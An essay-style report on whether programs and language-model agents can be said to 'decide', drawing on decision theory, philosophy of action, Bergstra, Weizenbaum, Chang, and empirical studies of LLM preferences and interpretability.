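However, this remedy can remove any circle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are no longer circular. If people may divide outcomes however they like, nobody's preferences ever violate transitivity, and the requirement has no content.

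Broome's solution is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the name of the rejected carmaker is not, for someone who cares only about returns. Applying the principle requires a view about what it is rational to care about, whereas many decision theorists had hoped to judge preferences only by whether they are consistent with each other. This is probably the best support the critics can find within decision theory, since Broome denies that the formal axioms can be used to assess preferences without judgements about which differences matter.

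Legislators make such judgements as well. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Barbara Kiviat on laws in many American states that limit how far car insurers may take into account "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or a child. Bereavement can lead to financial trouble, which may make a claim more likely. An insurer's program that only predicted claims could treat a widow in debt the same way as a gambler in debt. The legislators evidently thought that the cause of the debt mattered, and the insurer could not have learned this by improving its predictions.

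Not everyone accepts Broome's conclusion. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice whether, hypothetically, he would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. If he would, he really cares about what he is turning down, and his choices are rational. An engineer could put this question to a program only if its designers had given it separate entries for the two ways of staying at home. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes undivided and accept that transitivity is not required in every domain. That could let us criticise Herb and excuse Maurice, but someone would have to say which domains require transitivity.

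Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives defenders of machine decisions their most helpful reply. He argues that decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the chooser, and does not assess whether that description is legitimate. On this view, the judgement about which outcomes differ is made outside the theory, not concealed within it.

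If a program has explicit code, an observer can read there how it describes outcomes. The loan program distinguishes only two outcomes, repayment and default, and an engineer can report this without approving of it. With a trained network, an observer could count two outcomes as different only where doing so improves predictions of the network's behaviour. This tests whether the description is accurate, not what anyone ought to want. Filipović remarks that people who use decision theory only to describe choices do not regard the problem as significant. Broome's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that a machine chose rationally than for the claim that it chose.

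Still, Mamou's phrase "relevant to the agent" fits Maurice better than it fits the loan program. Maurice can tell us he would hate to be a coward. The program separates repayment from default because the difference matters to the lender.

### Working towards someone else's goal

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa argues that this dependence is part of what artificial agency is. Her main example is an app that monitors its user's mental health and has learned to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. This is like the lender's cost ratio, with a missed emergency in place of a default. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone cannot explain this caution, and that one also has to know that its designers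 wanted to encourage people to seek help.

Popa allows that machines can set goals of a kind, but thinks these are sub-goals that serve whatever the designers wanted. A Mars rover might learn that it explores more ground by first driving up a ridge. Reaching the ridge would then be a goal that nobody had given it, but exploring Mars would still be the scientists' goal. She contrasts this with animals, whose behaviour one can explain by survival and reproduction even if they have no idea of either. She thinks that even artificial creatures that reproduced would be doing so for human ends, perhaps because scientists had found it cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

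Popa still credits the more sophisticated machines with "minimal agency", which requires a system distinct from its surroundings that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. The goal needn't be the system's own. She even writes that the app "may decide to overestimate" the risk. But she assigns moral responsibility to people rather than machines, because people set the goals.

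I think she is right to distinguish deciding from owning the goal, because people routinely make decisions in pursuit of someone else's goal. A solicitor negotiating the sale of a house is pursuing the client's goal, but the solicitor still decides whether to hold out for another thousand pounds. This fits Moor's distinction between the power to decide and the ability to decide, since the solicitor has the ability and gets the power from the client.

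The contrast with animals is also less sharp than it looks. Breeders selected sheepdogs over generations for a human purpose. When a dog runs left to cut off a straying ewe, its inclination to herd comes from the breeders, but they did not decide that it should go left. Popa could answer that a dog also has goals that no breeder gave it, such as getting its dinner. That is true, and it may be a good reason to think that dogs matter in a way that rovers don't, but it has little to do with whether the dog decided to go left.

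People also choose from options that others supply. Voters don't draw up the ballot paper, and the critics would not say that whoever drew it up decided how they voted. A voter can spoil the ballot, however, or campaign for a different list next time, and the solicitor can tell the client that the asking price is absurd. The loan program cannot object to its two options or to the figure of 5. This difference bears on the ordinary sense of "decide", in which a person has to own the reasons for a decision. But the program would be just as unable to question its aims if nobody had supplied them, so the difference does not depend on where the aims came from.

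### A bank is not a loan officer

So far this report has compared the loan program with a person who weighs up an application. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this is the wrong comparison. Lenders, employers and universities rarely leave important decisions to one person's judgement. They use formal rules and many staff with limited roles, partly because individuals are inconsistent. Machine learning in such places mostly replaces part of a bureaucracy, so the better comparison is with the bureaucracy's rules.

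Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a program that takes over an institution's work should meet the institution's standards. They say, with the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, that institutions have to give reasons precisely because individual minds are inscrutable and prone to error. They therefore reject an excuse that defenders of automation often make, that people are black boxes too and so nobody should ask more of a program than of a human decider.

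Where the options and values come from depends on which of three forms the automation takes. A lender might have programmers translate its written policy into code. Whoever wrote the policy then supplies the values, although programmers who find it vague may fill the gaps with judgements they have no authority to make. Or the lender might train a program to imitate its loan officers' past decisions. The values are then the officers', but the program may match their decisions on different grounds. A program for grading essays, for instance, can agree with teachers fairly often by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether an essay makes sense. Finally, the lender might have a program learn from repayment records which applicants are likely to default, as in the example above.

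Talk of a machine's decision seems least appropriate when the machine applies written rules. Nobody says that a rulebook decided anything, and it is hard to see why that should change when a computer applies it. Rules can fail badly whether a person or a computer applies them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated system for deciding who was entitled to a carer. Its form asked about foot problems, and an assessor reported that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. A person with discretion would have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the assessor, also a person, filled in the field as it stood. Bureaucracies can restrict people to fixed options almost as tightly as programmers restrict programs.

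Long before banks had computers, people could say that "the bank" had refused someone a loan without having a particular employee in mind. So we already use "decide" where no single mind settled the question. A critic can answer that a bank has people in it who can explain the refusal and reverse it. That is a good reason to hold the bank to account, and it may be why the sentence sounds natural, but it doesn't follow that somebody must first have settled each of the bank's decisions in their own mind.

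### Weights that nobody chose

The critics' argument assumes that someone has ranked the outcomes. This is only partly true of learned rules. When a lender's program learns from repayment records, no employee decides that two years at the same address should count for more than a steady job. A clerk could apply the learned weights by hand. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that this kind of lender has automated the making of the rule, whoever or whatever applies it.

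A program's results can be far from anything that people chose, as with one that an American healthcare system used to select patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated how much black patients would benefit. Its developers had made it predict the cost of a patient's care, apparently as a stand-in for need, and black patients had cost less than others who were equally ill. On the usual account, nobody wanted to rank these patients lower. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that the real goal may have been to cut costs, in which case the developers chose the right target for a bad purpose. Either way, people chose the target, and the ranking followed from that choice and from how patients had been treated in the past.

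This weakens the claim that people settled the ranking in advance, but it doesn't make the values the machine's own. The loan program's weights represent how strongly each fact predicts default, so they affect its estimate of $p$ but not how bad a default is. Samuel's checkers program went a little further because its learned weights determined its intermediate goals, but Samuel still set the final goal of winning.

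The claim that someone must list the options is harder to defend. Suppose that the lender replaces its program with a language-model agent, a large language model connected to tools that turn its outputs into actions. The lender gives the agent access to email and tells it to deal with applications profitably. The agent might write to the applicant at 20 per cent to ask for a recent payslip, or suggest a smaller loan, though no designer listed either act. If the model builds its messages from a stock of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{470}$, possible sequences of 100 items. The designers supplied the stock and the email account, much as other people supply a child with a language. They can still forbid some acts, and the lender still supplied the aim. But "profitably" doesn't specify a period or a tolerance for risk, so the agent's messages may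 depend on an interpretation that the lender never gave.

How much people settle in advance varies. A policy written in code may leave nothing open, while the aim of winning at checkers leaves almost every move open. The loan program is in between. The lender fixed how much a default matters, and the program estimated the risk and compared the two acts. The applicant at 20 per cent would have got the loan if the lender had set the loss at 3, or if the program had estimated the risk at 15 per cent. The critics' argument shows only that the program did not decide alone. To conclude that it did not decide at all, even in the technical sense, they would also have to assume that a decider must supply its own options and values, a test that the solicitor and the voter would fail too.

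People are right to suspect a hidden normative judgement when a speaker leaves out the values supplied to the program. "Given a choice between approving and refusing, and a loss five times the gain, the program selected refusal" states the options and the values. "The program decided that she was not creditworthy" sounds like a finding about the applicant, even though a lender that set the loss at three times the gain would have approved her on the same evidence.

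## Does a decision need a will, an intention or consciousness?

A critic may accept that a decider can borrow its goals and still say that the loan program doesn't make up its mind. A solicitor who bargains over a house pursues her client's goal but makes up her own mind about the next offer, while the program compares two numbers and returns "refuse". Philosophers have offered several accounts of what making up one's mind involves, and each suggests a requirement that machines might fail. Critics need a requirement that people meet when they decide, since otherwise it would exclude human decisions too.

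### Settling what to do

In *Motivation and Agency* (2003), the philosopher Alfred Mele gives one of the most widely discussed accounts of deciding. He describes deciding to do something as a mental act of forming an intention to do it, which settles a person's uncertainty about what to do. The act is momentary, even if the deliberation before it is long. People can also acquire intentions without deciding. When Mele unlocks his office door in the morning, he does so intentionally but from habit, and the question of whether to unlock it never comes up. On this account, people decide much less often than they act. Moor's driver, who changes lanes while thinking about something else, may intend every manoeuvre without deciding on any of them.

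Mele is concerned with deciding *to do* something, as opposed to deciding *that* something is so. McCall (2020), in *Decision*, makes the same distinction. He calls the ability to weigh courses of action and then decide on one distinctively human, but adds that the higher animals may have it too.

An intention selects an act and also guides what a person does afterwards. Someone who has decided to bake a cake this afternoon stops considering the alternatives, buys eggs, and turns down an invitation that would clash. *Rational Powers in Action II* points out that decision theory covers the choice at a moment but not how that choice relates to intentional action. A simple chess program has nothing that guides its later moves in this way. It makes the move with the highest score and starts a new search on its next turn.

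Other programs, called "belief-desire-intention" agents, record the plan they have adopted and normally keep to it until they have carried it out or it has become impossible. Engineers influenced by the philosopher Michael Bratman have built them since the 1980s. A delivery robot of this kind could choose a route and then reject errands that would take it too far from that route. If an intention is whatever settles a question and guides later conduct, the robot has one.

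However, Mele calls deciding a *mental* act, and a critic can say that nothing in the robot is mental. That would exclude all machines only if the critic had a reason for saying so other than that the robot is a machine.

A critic might deny that programs decide on the grounds that deciding takes an act of will, whereas a score is just the result of a calculation. Gilbert Ryle attacked this view of the will in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If raising an arm is voluntary only because an act of will caused it, is the act of will voluntary too? If so, it needs another act of will to cause it, and so on without end. If not, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. An account like Mele's can avoid the regress by denying that a decision needs an earlier decision to cause it. But a critic who accepts this can't then deny that a program's selection is a decision merely because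 earlier states of the program produced it.

Consciousness is another possible requirement. Moor argued that people often decide unconsciously, and one experiment suggests that they may do so even when they are paying attention. In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. An electrical signal in the brain began, on average, about a third of a second before the time they reported. Libet concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of it. Mele disagrees because the signal might reflect an urge or a preparation to move, and not yet a decision. If Libet was right, requiring every decision to be conscious when it is made would exclude the decisions behind movements that most people would call voluntary.

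Critics have a stronger case if they require only that a decider be conscious some of the time. Libet's results don't affect this requirement, and every person who makes decisions meets it. It does exclude organisations, since a bank has no consciousness apart from its staff's, so "the bank decided" would have to be shorthand. It also excludes machines that aren't conscious, presumably including the thermostat and the loan program. It excludes all machines only if no machine could be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

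The usual defence of requiring consciousness is that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, so it has no stake in what it selects. This is a good reason to deny that the loan program can suffer from a bad decision, but a weaker reason to deny that it made one. An exhausted official who no longer cares what happens to applicants still decides their cases.

### Picking and choosing

Libet's volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than the next. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named this kind of selection *picking*, and contrasted it with *choosing*, which is selecting for a reason. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You want one and may take only one, but you have no reason to take any particular candy. If choosing for a reason presupposes a preference, you can't choose a candy,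 though you can still pick one. She quotes Leibniz, who wrote that in things that are absolutely indifferent "there can be no choice".

The calculating robot in the kitchen does something like both. When the bowl scores higher than the saucer, the robot uses the bowl because of its higher score. When the two tie, it uses whichever comes first in its list. The order of the list then explains what the robot does, much as the distance from your hand may explain which candy you take, but being first in the list doesn't count in the bowl's favour.

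A program that plays tic-tac-toe only by looking up moves in a stored table neither chooses nor picks. Someone who picks a candy thinks the candies are equally good. The table lists a move for each position but doesn't include any comparison with the other moves, so the program neither prefers one move nor is indifferent between them.

A critic can reply that the kitchen robot isn't choosing even when the bowl scores higher. The higher score causes the robot to use the bowl, but people who act for a reason think something counts in favour of what they do, and they can ask whether it really does. The cook might wonder whether a perfect omelette is worth the risk, whereas the robot never questions the utility it assigns to one.

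This requirement is demanding. It excludes the kitchen robot and the loan program, but if the critic reads it strictly, it also excludes much of what people do. A shopper who buys the cheaper of two tins has a reason, but may never have asked whether cheapness is a good one. If it's enough that she *could* ask, then she is choosing and the robot is not, but that difference comes from how engineers built the robot. They could give a program a procedure for checking its criteria against its other aims, and a critic who wanted to exclude that program too would have to explain why the procedure doesn't amount to asking.

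### Bergstra: choosing without deciding

The computer scientist Jan Bergstra would also deny that the robot decides, but his reasons have little to do with the mind. His *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) treats decisions as acts within an organisation, or at least among people who recognise one another's roles. One example is signing the contract for a second-hand car. The contract is what he calls the *decision outcome*, a tangible piece of information. It takes effect because of the signer's role, not because of what the signer does next. The decision taker also has explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will help realise them.

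Bergstra divides decision making into preparation and *decision taking*, the final step. Working out what the contract should contain is part of preparation. Decision taking usually follows a protocol. People selling a house, for example, check that they have all the keys and the meter readings, and that the buyer has insured the house.

Bergstra contrasts this with *action determination*, in which an agent works out what to do next from recent data and its rules of conduct, typically by selecting from a menu of actions. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red has to determine whether to stop and, if so, how hard to brake. A customer whom the staff are ignoring has to determine repeatedly whether to keep waiting. Neither produces a piece of information for other people to carry out, and the driver has no time to. All agents determine actions, including people, animals and programs. When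 they do so by rational rules, Bergstra calls it rational action determination, which is very close to deciding in the technical sense.

He therefore writes in one heading that software agents "choose without deciding". They can behave intelligently without storing any intentions or decision outcomes. He finds it hard to imagine a software agent acting in a role with authority unless it impersonates a human. Still, he calls decision taking an advanced feature for artificial agents, "though not an inaccessible feature".

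The loan program is a useful test case because it works inside an organisation and other people act on its output. The table compares it with a lending manager who signs a refusal.

| What decision taking requires | The manager | The loan program |
|---|---|---|
| A role that gives the outcome weight | her post at the bank | the bank's instruction that staff follow the program's output |
| Explicit intentions | to lend profitably, which she can state | none, only a gain of 1 and a loss of 5 |
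| An expectation of how the outcome serves them | that refusing will avoid a likely loss | a calculated 0 for refusal against −0.2 for approval |
| An outcome in the form of information | a signed letter | the entry "refused" in the applicant's file |
| Others who put it into effect | staff who close the application | the same staff |

The program most clearly fails the requirement for explicit intentions. An engineer could add a record stating that the aim is profit over five years and have the program use it when comparing options. That would meet the requirement if intentions are a matter of software design, which is how Bergstra discusses them. He might still say that the authority belongs to the bank, not the program. He describes the control of a software agent at several scales, from hardware upwards. At one of the highest, a human engineer makes decisions about deploying the software.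 At that scale, somebody decided to use the loan program, and the program only determines what happens to each applicant.

Bergstra's definition excludes much besides software. He thinks it implausible that animals encode their intentions in a piece of information, and he doubts that large groups of people can have intentions or expectations. His main example is the long dispute over the Hedwige polder, a stretch of Dutch farmland. One proposal was to return it to the tides to make up for the ecological damage from deepening the shipping route to Antwerp. Parliament at one point voted for a package in which the government would improve the channel, prepare to flood the polder, and also look for alternatives, which would take priority if they were attractive enough. Bergstra regards such votes as "social choice", which can have an outcome that no agent intended, so he thinks the polder could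 be flooded without anyone having decided to flood it.

He admits that these conclusions depend on a "sufficiently exotic definition" of a decision. Most people would say that parliament decides things and that a driver decides to brake, so his account is poor evidence that "the program decided" misuses the ordinary word. It is more useful to an organisation that wants to know where its decisions happen, because it focuses on who signed what and on what authority.

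Bergstra's account also differs from Mele's at almost every point. According to Mele, a woman who lies awake and resolves to leave her job has decided. Bergstra would not say so until she had produced something like a letter of resignation. An official who signs whatever her department gives her may never be uncertain about what to do, so Mele would probably say that she didn't decide to sign, but her signature could still be the outcome of a decision in Bergstra's sense. In 2018, an Australian court required something from each account, a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion.

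### Weizenbaum: deciding without choosing

For Bergstra, machines choose but don't decide. Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, is reputed to have held the reverse. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his 1976 book of that name, reports that deciding is "a computational activity" and that the capacity to choose is what makes us human.

The summary gives no page number, but Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes what seems to be the source, from page 259: "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". The sentence is about decisions made by "instrumental reason", not by computers. Instrumental reason, a term associated with the philosopher Max Horkheimer, means reasoning about how best to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and people reason this way too.

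Weizenbaum also applies the distinction to people. He says the workers Studs Terkel interviewed about their jobs make decisions all day but appear not to make choices. He compares them to a robot that explains its conduct by pointing to one branch in its program after another, until its last answer is "because you told me to". The explanation of an authentically human act, he thinks, ends with "because I chose to". So the distinction separates people from machines and also some human acts from others, though the usual summary leaves out the second point.

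Weizenbaum was willing to say that computers make decisions, but his usage was less consistent than his reputation suggests. His refusal on page 44 to call a computer's decision a "judgment" rests partly on determinism, since *Judging Computation* also quotes him describing a process "which could have only one outcome". Yet on page 227 he writes that computers can make psychiatric judgments and that they can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than people can. Berry also reports that by 1987 Weizenbaum was complaining that computer scientists speak too readily of systems that "understand, that see, decide, make judgments". Anyone who cites him as an authority for the view that machines decide should specify which of his statements they are relying on.

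The remark about coins implies that a computer's decision is a kind of picking. That seems inaccurate for a program like MYCIN, which recommended a drug because of facts about the patient's infection. But Weizenbaum was mainly arguing about which tasks to give computers. He thought even their correct decisions would rest on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. One could agree with him whether or not one would say that a computer "decides".

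Weizenbaum and Bergstra could agree about everything the loan program does and still describe it with opposite verbs. They differ more over what the program lacks. An engineer could partly supply the records and stored intentions that Bergstra requires for decision taking, but could not simply install Weizenbaum's "because I chose to", since a program told to give that answer would still be doing as it was told. However, making that reason a requirement for deciding would exclude many of Terkel's workers, and Weizenbaum himself said that those workers decide.

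### When the reasons run out

Just Tech adds that judgement, unlike calculation, can compare different kinds of things without first turning each into a number. The philosopher Ruth Chang has studied such comparisons, for example in *Hard Choices* (2017). Suppose someone is torn between a career in law and one in music, and neither seems better to her. It doesn't follow that they are equally good. If they were, adding a thousand pounds a year to the legal salary should make law the better option, but many people in her position would still be just as torn.

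*The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) gives a definition of this form: options $A$ and $B$ are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some improved version of $A$, $A^+$, is better than $A$ but not better than $B$. Chang says such options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

A program that gives each option a single utility can never be in this position. If neither $u(A)$ nor $u(B)$ is higher, they must be equal, and then

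$$u(A^+) > u(A) = u(B)$$

so the slightest improvement settles the matter. All its ties are like the tie between the candies. But an engineer could give each career two scores, one for income and one for fulfilment, and have the program prefer an option only if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. Let law be (8, 4), music (3, 9) and better-paid law (9, 4). Better-paid law beats law but does not beat music. The program now represents a hard choice, but the comparison gives it no way of making one.

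Some philosophers think people would be stuck too. *Beyond Rationalism* sets out the argument of a "rationalist", who holds that agents must always be able to work out what to do, because otherwise they could not explain their own actions. They could say only that they saw no reason to prefer A to B and did A. Joseph Raz disagrees with the rationalist and thinks reasons usually make several options worth taking without determining which one to take. The woman who becomes a musician can explain her choice by saying what is good about music, without having to show that law would have been worse.

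Chang thinks the person choosing can also commit herself to music, and so give herself a reason that she did not have before. From then on, fulfilment counts for more in her life than income does. Picking a candy is different because it leaves your attitude to the remaining candies unchanged. Someone who drifts into music because her friends did has not committed herself to anything.

A program could copy part of this. Suppose that after selecting music, perhaps at random, it starts counting fulfilment double when it adds up the scores. Law then comes to 16, better-paid law to 17 and music to 21, so the program will favour music if the question comes up again. Its first selection has changed how it ranks things, as a commitment would. A follower of Chang would say that a new setting is not a commitment unless someone stands behind it, and it's hard to name anything in this program that does.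 Chang herself proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them.

Commitment is a poor requirement for decisions in general, and Chang does not propose it as one. Someone who decides to take an umbrella when heavy rain is certain has reason enough and need not commit herself to anything. If decisions required commitment, neither she nor the woman who drifted into music would have decided. Chang's account therefore gives critics a reason to doubt that present machines make hard choices as people can, but not to deny that a chess program decides when one move clearly scores highest.

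### Deciding differently

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi accept that machines decide, and ask what goes into their decisions. They reject the common view that a machine decides as people do but without their prejudices. They write that comparing human and machine decisions is like comparing apples with oranges, not rotten apples with fresh ones.

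One difference is emotion. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in holding that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable, and they say that algorithms have none. Another is the kind of information a machine can use. Turning a life into data leaves out whatever the algorithm can't process and favours things that are easy to measure.

Solove and Matsumi use college admissions as an example. The most consistent method would consider only grades and test scores. But a college may also want to admit an applicant with unusual experience, or to balance the interests of the whole class, so it needs some consistency but also exceptions for special cases. Solove and Matsumi think this is difficult for machines because machines do poorly when told to be inconsistent. Taken literally, that is wrong, since a few random numbers would make any program inconsistent. Their better point is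 that the exceptions have to go to the right applicants, who are hard to specify in advance.

They make a similar argument about criminal sentences. An algorithm can try to predict whether someone will reoffend, but it can't settle how much that should count. There can be a correct answer to whether a defendant is guilty, but the right length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for. This is the same problem as setting the lender's cost ratio. But a human clerk who applies a table of fixed penalties doesn't settle how much each factor should count either, and few people would deny that the clerk makes decisions.

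Solove and Matsumi, writing for a 2023 symposium on ChatGPT, claim that decisions about people are worse without emotion and value judgement, and that machines lacked both at the time. They leave open whether machines always will. They don't claim that emotion or value judgement is part of what "decide" means. If it were, an admissions officer who went strictly by test scores would not be deciding. Some of what they describe already fits COMPAS, which uses fixed questions, better than it fits a language model, which can take an applicant's letter as input without anyone first reducing it to a form.

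Solove and Matsumi count the inconsistency of human decisions as partly a virtue. If a hundred admissions officers have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another, but a single program used by every college could reject her everywhere for the same bad reason. This argument would hold even if machines acquired everything they are said to lack.

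## Do language models and the agents built on them decide?

Suppose again that a lender hands its applications to a language-model agent, and the agent emails the applicant at 20 per cent to ask for a payslip. Whether the agent decided to send the email, even in the technical sense, depends on whether anything compared asking for a payslip with approving or refusing the application. An engineer can point to the lines of code that compare moves in a chess program, but a language model has no such lines. Researchers therefore look for signs of comparison in the model's answers, its internal activity and the reasoning it writes out.

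### From scores to emails

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain. For each new token, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

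$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new scores for the next token.

Suppose the agent has written "The next step is to", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 2 for "ask", 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "approve". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "ask" approaches 1.

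These scores rank the tokens, but not necessarily by their expected results. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At that stage, a high score for "ask" means only that similar text often continues that way. Developers usually train the model further, often by reward, which raises the scores of outputs like those that people or automatic tests have approved. Like the kitchen robot that learned by reward, the trained model may favour acts that turn out well without estimating their results.

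The random draw is a poor candidate for a decision because it is a lottery with unequal odds and compares nothing. Any comparison has to happen elsewhere. It could happen inside the network, if the network represents several continuations before it produces the scores. It could also happen in the text, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An agent might write, for example, that refusing would lose a good customer while asking would do no harm. Or engineers could have the model draft five emails and a second program score them. That system would be like Samuel's checkers program with emails in place of moves, and anyone who thinks Samuel's program made decisions should say the same of this one.

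An agent also needs a program that turns the model's text into actions. The program checks the output for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to search a database, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. *From chat to act*, an article on AI in rheumatology, gives the example of a patient who may have giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. An agent could fetch the latest blood test, check the patient's records for reasons to avoid steroids, and reserve an ultrasound slot. If the designers required a person to approve critical steps, the agent would only propose them.

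A fixed script could also perform those three steps, but an agent does more than a script when its next step depends on what it has just found. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agents in which the model breaks a goal into smaller tasks, evaluates its performance and changes its approach. The model's written plan can stay in its input while it works. If the plan then affects later steps, it serves part of the function that an intention serves for a person, as stored plans do in belief-desire-intention agents.

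Because of the random draw, the same agent may treat the same application differently each time. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs would produce about 67 requests for a payslip, 24 refusals and 9 approvals. This could mean that the agent has no settled view about this applicant, or that it prefers to ask for a payslip and the percentages measure how strong that preference is.

### Steady and unsteady preferences

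*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats such percentages as a measure of preference. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and presented each pair in both orders.

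They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. When preferences are incoherent, no set of utilities predicts them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions became more accurate as language models got larger.

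They also counted how often a model's preferences among three outcomes were circular. If coin tosses settled all three comparisons, a quarter of the triples would be circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. This was roughly true even for lotteries without stated odds. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to an average over the possible candidates.

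On the behavioural reading of preference, a program that must answer "A" or "B" automatically satisfies the completeness axiom, but this format does not guarantee a low rate of circular preferences. Still, the models were answering a questionnaire, and their answers did not bring about the outcomes they chose. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to an ordinary choice when they let models reply freely to questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities capture something beyond the A-or-B format, although they fail to predict many of the answers.

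Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, varying only whether the answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The temperature was zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the shifts.

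In a second test, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, roles they thought should agree about what makes a good letter. Changing the role still significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

These results are less damaging than they may look, because layout affects people's survey answers too. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts with differences between countries, not with how far the same people's answers would shift if someone reversed the options. Mazeika and colleagues also tested changes of form, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with "Red" and "Blue", and put long passages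 about software in front. The rankings stayed much the same. The two papers asked different kinds of question, and a model could have steady preferences about whether a child survives but no steady opinion about cover letters.

The two papers conflict over one result. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving different numbers of people, and calculated from its choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare pairs of countries. The model again ranked some countries above others when it had four possible answers, each favouring one country in the pair. When they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that for every pair.

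Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this kind of criticism. They found that GPT-4o chose 10,000 dollars over a car and a car over 1,000 dollars, but when the sum was 3,000 dollars, it picked whichever option came first. They concluded that always answering "A" expressed indifference, and averaging over both orders turns such answers into a tie. But this works only if a model breaks ties by position. If a weak association with a country's name breaks the tie, the result will look exactly like a preference for that country.

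The answer "No preference" doesn't settle the question either. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities if asked outright. A person might sincerely say that all lives matter equally and still lean one way when forced to choose. We would learn more from watching how an agent distributes scarce medicine between countries than from either questionnaire. Developers have also released far more capable models since these experiments, and these may have steadier preferences if coherence keeps growing with scale, but that is an extrapolation.

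In the technical sense, a decision requires a ranking at the time of selection, but that ranking need not last. Someone who prefers fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday still decides what to eat on both days. So the instability that Khan and colleagues found does not show that models make no decisions. It is a bigger problem for explanations that appeal to what a model wants. It is also a bigger problem for List's condition that a system's goals, rather than low-level details, should make the difference to what it does, because the order in which a survey lists its answers looks like a low-level detail.

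Coherent answers also don't show that a model compares anything, since the threshold robot's behaviour was perfectly coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could use a simple formula to estimate the utilities from some models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The activity therefore contains that information, but the models' answers may not depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

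### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, their employer. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how features influenced one another in the substitute, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

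In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought and to look for a rhyme only at the end.

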